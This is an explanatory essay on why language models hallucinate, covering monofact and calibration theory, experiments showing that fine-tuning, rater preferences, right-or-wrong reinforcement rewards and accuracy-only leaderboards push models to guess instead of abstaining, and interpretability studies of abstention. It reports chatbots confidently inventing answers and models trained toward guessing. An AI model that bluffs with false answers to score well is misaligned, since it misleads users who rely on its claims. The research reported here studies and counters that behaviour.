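In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the link between facts seen only once and errors by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and then had them generate 10,000 records. One possible error is naming the wrong director for a real film.

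As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the error rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. An error rate of about 50% when all facts were seen once is consistent with the bound because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the share of once-seen facts.

Miao and Kearns then trained versions of T5 and GPT-2, small language models from around 2019, on invented biographies. The models again made fewer errors when fewer facts appeared only once in the training data. To test the role of miscalibration separately, they kept the share of these facts fixed at about 28% and repeated 5% of the biographies ten times late in training. In the smallest T5 model, miscalibration rose and the error rate fell by roughly 40%, as the theory suggests.

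GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, behaved differently. Late repetition increased its errors, while early repetition reduced them by 8% to 10%. Repeating examples at both stages had little effect on either model. The results support the general relationship but don't provide a reliable way to reduce errors. *PNAS* published the study in 2026 and lists its reviewers as Kalai and Vempala, who had proposed the theory it tested.

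The 40% reduction is also weak evidence of how a model will answer users' questions. Miao and Kearns measured these errors in biographies that the model wrote freely, so it could avoid mistakes by writing about people it had learned well. When they asked for a particular person's details, accuracy stayed about the same with repetition, and ordinary training eventually did slightly better. Repetition had made the model more likely to write about familiar people, but had not taught it to answer "I don't know" about the others.

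### Facts that are not random

Real facts are rarely as random as the proof assumes. A surname gives a clue to where a person comes from, and a chemist can often guess which untested compounds are stable. Where such clues exist, a model can do better than chance on facts it has never seen, and the singleton rate overstates how many errors it must make.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. It adds a middle group of statements that the training data makes plausible but neither confirms nor rules out. If each has an even chance of being true, a model that proposes them will make, on average, one error for every discovery. Better evidence in the training data improves that ratio, but a model that makes discoveries this way will still make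 some errors as long as any doubt remains.

They tested this on two openly available models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemma 3 12B. One task was to propose the chemical formula of a material with given properties. The researchers varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. When this share was higher, both models correctly predicted more of the materials added to a public database after the training data was collected. In a further test on unseen materials from the same version of the database as the training examples, gpt-oss-20b produced both correct new formulas and false ones more often as the share rose.

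This is looser than the birthday case, because what appears once is a combination of elements, which several materials can share. But it suggests that the relationship holds in larger models and for facts that follow patterns. Guesses can also be useful here, unlike made-up birthdays, because a chemist can test a proposed material in the laboratory.

### Whether errors are inevitable

Many readers took the work of Kalai and colleagues to mean that chatbots will always make things up, as in The Decoder's article *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up*. Illinois Tech's librarians tell students in *Hallucinations are inherent to AI* that hallucinations are inevitable, and they list the 2025 preprint among their references. OpenAI had rejected the claim that hallucinations are inevitable when it announced the preprint: "They are not, because language models can abstain when uncertain."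 Kalai and Vempala had included a similar warning in their earlier paper, though its title was easy to misread in the same way.

The preprint gives a simple counterexample. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could reply to "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and "3+8", and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never make an error, but it would be a very poor language model because its output wouldn't match the text that people write. The theorem applies to models that match that text closely enough to have a small δ.

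The theorem already allows for training text with many examples of "I don't know", and they don't remove the bound. These examples reflect what the writers didn't know, but to avoid errors the model would have to abstain on what it doesn't know itself. Suppose that when a birthday comes up, the source text gives a date 70% of the time and says "I don't know" the other 30%. A calibrated model learns those proportions, so when it is asked about someone it has never seen, it abstains 30% of the time and makes up a date the other 70%.

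If the model instead always abstains on people it has never seen, its replies about them differ from the source text by 70 points. Subtracting a δ that large reduces the bound to zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect models to be poorly calibrated once developers have trained them not to hallucinate, and post-training does tend to reduce calibration.

"Calibration" has two meanings here. δ measures whether a model writes the same mix of text as its source, while the weather forecaster's kind of calibration is about confidence in individual answers. A model can give up the first kind and keep the second, which it needs to abstain on the right questions.

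Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent errors. A model that puts all its probability on one wrong date is badly calibrated and always wrong. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, studied Kalai and Vempala's original setting, where unseen statements are all equally likely to be true. They proved that any model that produces statements outside its training data will, with high probability, produce some false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. Collecting more training text doesn't eliminate these errors as long as the model keeps producing new statements. The model can avoid them by abstaining when it has no basis for a claim.

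*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucination is inevitable for any model, not just a base model. One of its proofs lists all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the true answers so that each model gets at least one question wrong. The proof counts every reply other than the true answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know", much as binary grading treats abstentions like wrong answers.

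Another of their proofs uses the halting problem, the task of determining whether any given computer program will eventually finish. Turing proved that no program can solve it in every case. A model that has to answer yes or no each time will therefore be wrong infinitely often, but a model that may abstain doesn't have to be wrong at all. Mohsin and colleagues consider abstention, but object that refusing to answer "reveals incompleteness". It does, but a gap in a model's knowledge is not a plausible error. Their results, including one about the limited amount of information any model can store, show that no model can answer everything correctly, but not that a model must give a false answer when it lacks the true one.

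## How later training changes the choice between answering and abstaining

The proofs about base models hold only while a model's output closely matches the text it learned from, and post-training deliberately changes that output. Developers can therefore use post-training to teach a model to say "I don't know", but each of the usual stages can also teach it to guess.

### Demonstrations of unfamiliar facts

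The people or models that write demonstrations for instruction tuning often have information that the model in training lacks. Suppose a demonstration answers "Where is Benedict located?" with "Hubbard County", a fact the model did not learn in pretraining. The model can't recall this answer, so the example may instead teach it to name a place whenever someone asks for one. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and others raised this suspicion in 2023.

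Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model from 2023. To find out what the model already knew, they first asked it each question with ten different sets of example questions and answers, collecting its top answer and 16 randomly sampled ones each time. They labeled a fact unknown if none of these 170 answers was right, and about 36% of the facts were unknown by this test.

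They then trained copies of the model on question sets of equal size, with different shares of unknown facts, and tested them on other questions. The copies learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Early in training, when a copy had learned few of the unknown facts, including them did almost no harm. As it learned more of them, its accuracy on the test questions fell roughly in a straight line:

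accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 · *k* − 8.3 · *u*

Here *k* and *u* are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. If half of the set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% at the end of training.

The damage was largest when the training set contained only unknown facts. On questions that the base model had reliably answered correctly, accuracy fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% at the end of training. The model gained less than 3 points on unknown test questions. Accuracy also fell, though less steeply, on seven types of question that did not appear in training, so learning where obscure places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

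All of these copies answered every question, so the experiment shows wrong answers replacing right ones, not replacing abstentions. Gekhman and colleagues think the model learned to give answers that have no basis in what it knows. Another possibility is that the model gives the new facts as answers where they don't belong. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that newly learned answers became more likely even in unrelated contexts. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

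A further test is more informative about abstention. Gekhman and colleagues took the training set that was half unknown and replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". Their results, converted to shares of all test questions, are:

| Answers given for unknown facts | When training stopped | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | Best point | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
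| The true answer | End | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Best point | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | End | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

At the best stopping point, the change removed about 60% of the errors and lowered accuracy by 6.7 points. The model also applied "I don't know" to questions it had not seen in training, so it had not just memorized which questions to decline. Katie Kang and colleagues similarly found that when a fine-tuned model is given an unfamiliar question, its reply resembles the replies to unfamiliar questions in its training data.

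The experiment tested one model, now old, on short factual questions, so the exact numbers matter less than the mechanism. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta applied the lesson when instruction-tuning Llama 3 by keeping the examples consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining.

### Raters can only penalize the errors they notice

The people who rate replies for preference training can discourage abstention by marking down hedged answers, and Zhou and colleagues suspect raters often did this. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) similarly suggest that preference data may contain few refusals or fail to reward them.

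Instructions to raters can discourage abstention without mentioning it. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on 5,214 prompts by asking labelers to judge whether a reply was what the user would have wanted. This was an evaluation, but the criterion is also a natural one for training. Someone who asks for a birthday wants a date, so "I don't know" is disappointing even when it is the best reply available.

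Better instructions help only if raters can detect errors. Suppose a rater ranks a right answer above "I don't know" and "I don't know" above a wrong answer, but notices only a share *s* of wrong answers and takes the rest for right. If a guess is right with probability *p*, it beats an abstention with probability

*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)

Suppose a rater prefers correct answers to "I don't know" and prefers "I don't know" to errors they catch, but catches only 40% of errors. A guess that is right 20% of the time would then beat "I don't know" in 68% of comparisons. If the rater catches less than half of the errors, guesses win most comparisons even when every guess is wrong. This simplified model shows how raters can reward guessing even if they rank "I don't know" above a wrong answer. Raters with the time and sources to check facts would catch more errors, while raters who prefer confident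 prose would favor guesses even more.

### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI compared the probability that GPT-4 gave its chosen option on multiple-choice questions with how often that option was right. The average gap between the two was 0.7 percentage points before post-training and 7.4 points afterwards.

Post-training changed how well the model's probabilities distinguished answers it was likely to get right from those it was likely to get wrong. Selective abstention depends on that distinction. The model had not become less knowledgeable. OpenAI reports that the base and post-trained versions did equally well, on average, on the multiple-choice parts of the exams it tested.

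Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found a similar pattern in open-ended answers. Like Wei and colleagues, they measured a model's confidence by how often it gave its most common answer, but they counted replies with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", as one answer. Across models from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated. Instruction-tuned models were not, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

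Their explanation resembles the argument about δ in the theory of pretraining. A miscalibrated base model could lower its loss by shifting some probability, so pretraining should correct the miscalibration, provided the model can predict its own answer before it starts writing. Step-by-step reasoning makes that prediction harder because the answer depends on reasoning the model hasn't done yet. Post-training replaces the loss with other goals, which removes the pressure toward calibration.

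It is less clear which stage of post-training harms calibration, because GPT-4's plots compare only the start and the end. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning harmed calibration significantly, while subsequent training on human preferences had little further effect. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models with their base versions and found that instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average but increased calibration error by 13.1 points. Formatting the question as a chat added another 2.7 points of error. Preference training remains a plausible cause of guessing, but the evidence that it harms calibration is weaker than GPT-4's plots suggest.

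Some of the loss is also easy to undo. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic examined a model trained on human preferences. Its probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5, which evens out the probabilities of different outputs, largely fixed this on several tasks. At that temperature, a 95% preference for one of two options becomes about 76%. If such a simple correction works, the model must have kept much of the information about which answers are doubtful. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that this method can't correct.

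### A reward of 1 or 0

Developers now use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train models on mathematics, code and other tasks where a program can check the result. In its simplest form, a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, as in binary grading.

The effect on abstention follows from a short calculation. On a given question, let the model abstain with probability *a*, and let its answer be right with probability *p* when it does answer. Its expected reward is

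*R* = (1 − *a*)*p*

A neural network represents the tendency to abstain as a number *z*, called a logit, which can take any value. The probability is *a* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), so a higher *z* means more abstention. When *z* changes slightly, *a* changes at the rate *a*(1 − *a*). The expected reward therefore changes at the rate

d*R*/d*z* = −*a*(1 − *a*)*p*

Training moves *z* in whatever direction raises the reward. The expression is negative whenever *p* is above zero and the model still sometimes abstains, so training lowers *z* and the model abstains less often.

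If the model abstains half the time and its guesses are right half the time, the rate is −0.125. If only 5% of the guesses are right, it is −0.0125. The push toward answering is ten times weaker but has the same direction, and wrong guesses don't counteract it. Training slows when *a* is close to 0 or 1, but the only stable endpoint is a model that always answers.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, derive a more general formula that also covers grading that deducts points for errors. Under such grading, training can push the model toward abstaining when its answer is unlikely to be right. If errors lose no points, their formula is the same as the one above but with the opposite sign, because they track the tendency to answer.

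### Questions the model never gets right

If a model never answers a question correctly (*p* = 0), it gets no reward whether it guesses or abstains, so training on that question favors neither.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular training method, samples several replies to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the replies in a group of eight fail, they all score 0, and GRPO favors none over the others. If only one succeeds, GRPO reinforces it and makes the other seven less likely, whether they were errors or abstentions.

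Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, calculate that such a group of *n* replies, with a reward of 1 or 0, produces an expected push of (*n* − 1)*a*(1 − *a*)*p* away from abstention, which is the earlier expression multiplied by *n* − 1. This result applies to a version of GRPO that compares each reward with the average and makes no further adjustment.

The standard version also divides by the spread of rewards in the group, which gives rare successes more weight. In a group of eight replies, a lone success gets a weight of about 2.6, while each of four successes gets a weight of 1. But on hard questions, few groups contain any success. If a model abstains half the time and 1% of its guesses are right, only about 4% of groups of eight contain a correct answer, compared with about 73% if 30% of its guesses are right.

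Direct training therefore discourages abstention mainly on questions the model has some chance of getting right. If a model also stops abstaining on questions it can't answer, the effect must have spread from training on other questions. This is plausible because a neural network uses the same parameters for every question. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, an update on one question changes the model's behavior on another to the extent that its answers to both depend on the parameters in similar ways.

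Their experiments with code show how strong this spillover can be. They trained two small models to judge whether programs were correct or buggy. A "buggy" verdict earned a reward only if the model also gave an input on which the program failed, so it could never earn one on a correct program. Yet when the researchers set that reward very high, the models judged only 45% and 52% of the correct programs to be correct.

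### Tests of reinforcement learning

To test how such training affects abstention, Shi and colleagues trained four small models on about 40,000 competition math problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Every problem included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

They then tested the models on questions with no answer. Some were math problems with a missing or contradictory condition, and others were factual questions such as where all aliens are located. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had abstained on 30% of one set of math problems before the training and abstained on 8% afterwards. Abstention fell for all four models on all three test sets, to these levels:

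| Abstention after training | Math word problems | Factual questions | Altered competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 9% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 1% | 0% |

All the training problems had answers, so the drop in abstention on unanswerable test questions had to come from generalization. The drop extended from mathematics to factual questions. Only "I don't know" in the required format counted as abstaining, so a reply that pointed out the missing condition in other words may have counted as a failure. This could make abstention look rarer than it was, but it doesn't easily explain why the rates fell consistently under the same rule. When the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded abstention on those, most of the rates rose sharply.

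*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of situations. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out a necessary detail. One example is how much Prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't stated. The main measure is the share of these questions on which a model abstains, and asking for the dog's weight counts as abstaining.

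One study separated the stages of post-training by testing Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a version after each stage. Instruction tuning and preference training both tended to increase abstention where it was appropriate. The main exception was questions with missing context, on which abstention fell sharply during instruction tuning. The final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics and precise instructions, reduced abstention.

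They also compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the instruction-tuned models they came from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even on the mathematical and scientific questions where reasoning helps most. This is limited evidence about the effect of rewards, because both models learned to reason by imitating worked solutions from stronger models and were not themselves trained with a right-or-wrong reward. The Tülu comparison isolates the effect of the reward better, although it involves only one family of models.

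As the researchers raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable questions improved, but its abstention on unanswerable ones stayed flat or got worse. The model often expressed doubt in its reasoning but gave a definite answer anyway, sometimes after inventing the missing detail. When the researchers varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1, the results were mixed.

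An automatic judge decided whether each reply was an abstention and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models are not meaningful. The models are also old. But the RLVR result matches both the calculation and Shi and colleagues' experiment.

The Tülu results look less favorable when judged by overconfidence. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows the same sequence of versions and finds that confident errors increased with preference training and again with RLVR. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, also report that RLVR makes models overconfident in wrong answers. The finding about preference training doesn't contradict *AbstentionBench*, because a model can get better at declining questions about the unknowable future while becoming more certain of its mistakes on ordinary questions.

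### Rewards for false statements along the way

A right-or-wrong reward can also reinforce specific false claims. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, point out that the reward depends only on the final answer. A model asked to name the highest mountain might write in its reasoning that Mount Everest is in Arizona, retract that claim, and correctly answer "Mount Everest". Training then reinforces the whole text, including the claim about Arizona.

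One study trained six open models with GRPO on two sets of factual questions. It used another model to find false statements in reasoning that had led to correct answers, then turned each statement into a multiple-choice question. The models chose the false statement more often after the point in training where it appeared than before, by 4.83 points on average. For false statements the models made about questions outside the training set, the rise was only 0.17 points, so general changes during training can't explain the larger rise.

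Retracting a false statement made almost no difference to how well the model remembered it. The effect was strongest on hard questions, where GRPO gives the few successful replies more weight. It persisted through another round of training, and adding a common penalty for moving too far from the starting model shrank it by only about half a point.

In a test closer to abstention, the researchers replaced one of the other wrong options with "None of the above", which was then the right choice. After a model was rewarded for a text containing the false statement, it chose "None of the above" 7.23 points less often on average. The rate fell for every model on both question sets, by 4.4 to 17.6 points. False statements about questions outside the training set showed no consistent trend.

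Choosing "None of the above" is not quite the same as saying "I don't know", and a model that picks a falsehood from a list might not write it without seeing it there. Atmakuru and Goyal also measured how likely the models were to write the false statements themselves, and that probability rose sharply too. The models therefore became more likely to give false facts when they answered, as well as less likely to abstain.

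### Post-training can also reduce errors

None of this makes post-training harmful on balance. OpenAI credits it with improving GPT-4's factual accuracy, and GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's internal factuality tests. The two models also differ in other ways, so the whole gain can't be attributed to post-training.

Post-training can also make models abstain much more often. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer far more SimpleQA questions than its predecessor o4-mini, and Gemini 4 Carbon rarely gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. Base models do not abstain selectively by default, so developers must have added this behavior through training or some other method.

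Kirichenko and colleagues increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models by adding a general instruction that described when a model should not give a definite answer. The models did not decline many more answerable questions as a result. The researchers doubt that the instruction fixes the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty, but the result shows that these models could abstain more often than they did by default.

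### Signals of uncertainty inside the model

Kadavath and colleagues tested two ways to estimate whether a model knows an answer. In the first, they showed a model a proposed answer and asked for the probability that it was true. With a suitable prompt, larger models gave better calibrated probabilities. In the second, they trained a model to predict from the question alone whether it knew the answer, using the share of its sampled answers that were correct as training data.

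Gekhman and colleagues found that checking whether the correct answer ever appeared among PaLM 2-S's 170 attempts at a question identified unknown facts better than asking the model to judge whether that answer was correct. But checking attempts this way requires the right answer, which isn't available when a user asks a new question, so the method is better suited to choosing training examples than to deciding when to abstain.

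Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku for the point at which such signals fail to affect the reply. It traced the model's features, which are recurring patterns of internal activity, and found some for "can't answer" that were active by default when a user asked a question. A familiar name activated other features that suppressed the "can't answer" ones. The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but said it didn't know when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar names, the model claimed that Batkin played chess.

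The same mechanism can cause an error without outside interference. When the model was asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to suppress "can't answer", although the model could not recall the titles of his papers. The difference between recognizing a person's name and knowing the requested fact matters most for people who are moderately well known.

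*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten instruction-tuned models from five families, with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. Just before a model writes its first word, it has a score for every word it could begin with. The researchers took the highest score among words that don't begin an abstention and subtracted the highest score among words that do. They call the difference the margin, and when it is positive, the model leans toward answering. The margin's sign matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

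The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones. In a random pair with one of each, the unanswerable question had the lower margin about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So the models had some information about whether a question was answerable before they began to write. But the margin was still positive on 27% of the unanswerable questions, meaning the models leaned toward answering them.

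The researchers attached an adjustable gate to each component of the network to find the ones responsible, and trained the gates to separate the two kinds of question. They then pushed all the gates toward open, and separately toward closed. The components whose gates resisted mattered for the decision, and they made up about 5% of the total in the typical model.

The components that favored answering were concentrated in earlier layers, while those that favored abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse a decision to answer. Moderately amplifying the components that favored abstaining reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it also raised abstention on answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even extreme amplification did not eliminate answers to unanswerable questions, whereas extreme amplification of the components that favored answering nearly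 eliminated abstention on answerable ones.

This sequence seems to differ from Anthropic's account, in which abstention is the default and familiar names switch it off. Many of Nguyen and colleagues' questions came with a passage that lacked the necessary information, while Anthropic's examples relied on facts about people. The two studies also used different models, which may have been trained differently, so there is no reason to expect a single mechanism in all of them.

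Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small separate program to decide when to abstain, using only the activity of the components they had identified. It was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than decisions based on the sign of the margin, and unwarranted abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. It also improved decisions on two datasets it had not seen in training. The models therefore contained information that their first words did not fully reflect.

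The study covers questions that nobody could answer from the information given. It leaves out questions that have an answer the model hasn't learned, such as when Adam Kalai's birthday is. It also includes no base models, so it can't show whether post-training created the imbalance between answering and abstaining or left it in place.

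## Why accuracy-based leaderboards reward guessing

Grading can discourage abstention even if a developer never trains a model on right-or-wrong rewards. Developers compare models by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks grade "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining explains why models start out making plausible errors, and that grading helps explain why those errors survive post-training.

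### Why abstaining never earns the best score

The core of the argument is a short result called Observation 1. It applies to any grader that scores every reply 1 or 0, gives every abstention 0, and accepts at least one answer. Observation 1 states that for a test-taker who knows these rules, abstaining never has the highest expected score, whatever they believe about which answer is right.

The proof takes a few lines. An abstention scores 0 for certain. An answer that has a probability *p* of being right has an expected score of

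*p* · 1 + (1 − *p*) · 0 = *p*

The number of possible answers is finite and at least one of them is right, so their probabilities of being right add up to at least 1. At least one answer therefore has a *p* above zero, and giving it has a higher expected score than abstaining.

On a four-option question, a test-taker who doesn't know the answer scores 0.25 on average by guessing, or 0.5 after ruling out two options, while abstaining scores 0. OpenAI gives the example of guessing someone's birthday, where a random date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that guessed would get about 3 right and 997 wrong, and would still rank higher on accuracy than a model that always abstained.

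In the 2025 preprint, OpenAI compares a Model A, which abstains when unsure and never hallucinates, with a Model B, which is similar but always guesses. Suppose both know 60% of the answers, and add a Model C that knows only 55% and also guesses. If the guesses are random, the results are:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers known | 60% | 60% | 55% |
| When unsure | Abstains | Guesses | Guesses |
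| Accuracy, four-option questions | 60% | 70% | 66% |
| Wrong answers, four-option questions | 0% | 30% | 34% |
| Accuracy, birthdays | 60% | 60.1% | 55.1% |
| Wrong answers, birthdays | 0% | 39.9% | 44.9% |

On the four-option test, Model C scores higher than Model A despite having less knowledge. On the birthday test, guessing gains Model B a tenth of a point, too little to notice on a test of a few thousand questions. Observation 1 gives the direction of the incentive but not its size, which depends on how good the guesses are. Partial knowledge makes most guesses better than a random date, so real open-ended tests probably fall between these two cases.

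Better models and web search reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. According to OpenAI, some models get nearly 100% on simple tests such as SimpleQA, so they have little need to guess there. But some questions have no answer that a model could find, such as the birthday of someone who has never published it. When a search finds nothing, binary grading still favors guessing over admitting uncertainty.

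Observation 1 describes the best strategy on a test, but people mostly use chatbots outside tests. Kalai and colleagues say models are always in exam mode. In November 2025, they asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none asked for context. DeepSeek-V3 made up birthdays for Kalai even when OpenAI told it to reply only if it knew. Nobody was scoring these replies, so any effect of grading must have come earlier, while developers were building the models.

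### What ten popular benchmarks reward

To find out how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined four influential leaderboards in June 2025. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard combine existing benchmarks, while SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) each rank models on their own questions. Together they use ten benchmarks, which the OpenAI preprint lists one by one:

| Benchmark | What it tests | How it scores | Credit for "I don't know" |
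|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | Multiple choice | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Graduate-level questions in 14 subjects | Multiple choice | None |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | Automatic checks | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Match with reference answer | None |
| WildBench | Requests from real users | Rating from 1 to 10 | Partial |
| BBH | 23 varied tasks | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
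| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | Match with reference answer | None |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | Multiple choice | None |
| SWE-bench | Programming problems from GitHub | Code passes tests | None |
| HLE | Expert questions from dozens of fields | Multiple choice or match with reference answer | None |

WildBench is the only exception, and even there an abstention may rank below a flawed answer. The language model that rates each reply is instructed to give a 3 or 4 to replies that don't help the user solve the problem, and a 5 or 6 to fair replies with some issues, such as factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" seems to belong in the lower group, but this is inferred from the instructions. Kalai and colleagues report no test of how the grader rates actual abstentions.

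The *Nature* version of April 2026 gives the same count for the same ten benchmarks. It adds that automatic graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics. A wrong guess can then earn a point, which raises the expected score for guessing above *p*.

HLE also reports calibration error, which was above 70% for most models at the time, but calibration error does not measure how often a model hallucinates. For example, a model that always answers correctly but reports 0% confidence has the worst possible calibration error and no hallucinations.

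Some tests give credit for abstaining. HELM is a collection of hundreds of evaluations, and its safety leaderboard includes BBQ, a test of social bias. One BBQ question describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The right answer is that nobody can tell, so Observation 1 doesn't apply. But HELM Capabilities, the leaderboard that HELM features first, doesn't include BBQ.

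The researchers surveyed only ten benchmarks from four leaderboards, which they chose for influence rather than at random. One of the four, the Open LLM Leaderboard, stopped updating in 2025. The survey is good evidence about the tests that got the most attention in mid-2025, but weaker evidence about testing as a whole.

### Leaderboards in 2026

At least one prominent leaderboard has since changed its main score. Version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, combines nine evaluations. AA-Omniscience, the company's test of factual recall, makes up 15% of the score: 10% for accuracy and 5% for how rarely a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one. Version 4.0 already included AA-Omniscience, along with GPQA Diamond and HLE.

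Most of the index still gives credit only for a correct or passing result. The parts scored this way, including the accuracy component of AA-Omniscience, add up to 60% of the weight. Another 35% comes from office, automation and coding tasks with more detailed scoring. In the office tasks that carry the most weight, an agent has the option to abandon a task it finds impossible, but its instructions include the warning "Do not use it to escape difficulty."

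Artificial Analysis has gone further in a test outside the index, a set of legal tasks built with Harvey, a legal AI company. The test gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if the work meets every requirement. This removes the reward for bluffing in otherwise good work, but it doesn't reward abstention, because an unfinished document also scores zero.

A model that knows more than its competitors can also rank first despite a tendency to guess, even when the ranking penalizes wrong answers. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.2 has both the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, according to Artificial Analysis. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered about 12% of the questions wrong. That is more than half of the 21% it did not get right, which means it gave wrong answers more often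 than it abstained.

### How a score could shape a model

Leaderboards affect what users see only if scores influence developers' decisions and those decisions change the model. Some of these steps have better evidence than others.

Companies compete publicly on accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included GPQA, SWE-bench and HLE, and that OpenAI has published results on the same three. Developers also often present accuracy as the main result on SimpleQA, as Google did when it announced Gemini 3, although the benchmark's creators did not intend this. These published results don't show what companies change in order to win.

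Kalai and colleagues say that developers in effect optimize scores throughout their choice of data, architectures and algorithms. The researchers offer no internal records or examples, so outsiders have to rely on their word, though three of the four worked at OpenAI and were well placed to see it happen.

Scores could also decide which methods a developer adopts and which version of a model it releases. In an experiment with four leading models, Kalai and colleagues found that a simple method for catching doubtful answers reduced errors but lowered accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. This is an inference, and Kalai and colleagues name no company that rejected such a method for this reason. OpenAI's release of GPT-5-thinking-mini is a counterexample, since the model was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini.

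The best evidence that accuracy-based scoring changes the model itself comes from using it as a training reward. Shi and colleagues found that rewarding only correct answers to math problems made small models almost stop saying "I don't know", even on factual questions. But developers may use such rewards whether or not a leaderboard exists, because a program can easily check the answers. That also makes right-or-wrong grading attractive for benchmarks, so the reward and the leaderboard may resemble each other without one having led to the other.

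Strong evidence shows that companies advertise accuracy and that right-or-wrong training suppresses abstention, but the link between the two is mostly inferred. OpenAI says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations", but that accuracy-only scoreboards motivate developers to build models that guess, which is one reason hallucinations persist.

### Why one more test may not help

Researchers have built many hallucination benchmarks as a remedy, but these "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community," according to a 2025 report from Stanford's AI Index that OpenAI quotes.

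The preprint explains why by comparing hallucination with a harmless verbal habit. Some chatbots used to begin too many replies with "Certainly". A developer can fix that with a single test, because dropping the word barely affects any other score. But replacing guesses with abstentions lowers the score on every benchmark with binary grading, so a test that penalizes hallucination conflicts with those benchmarks.

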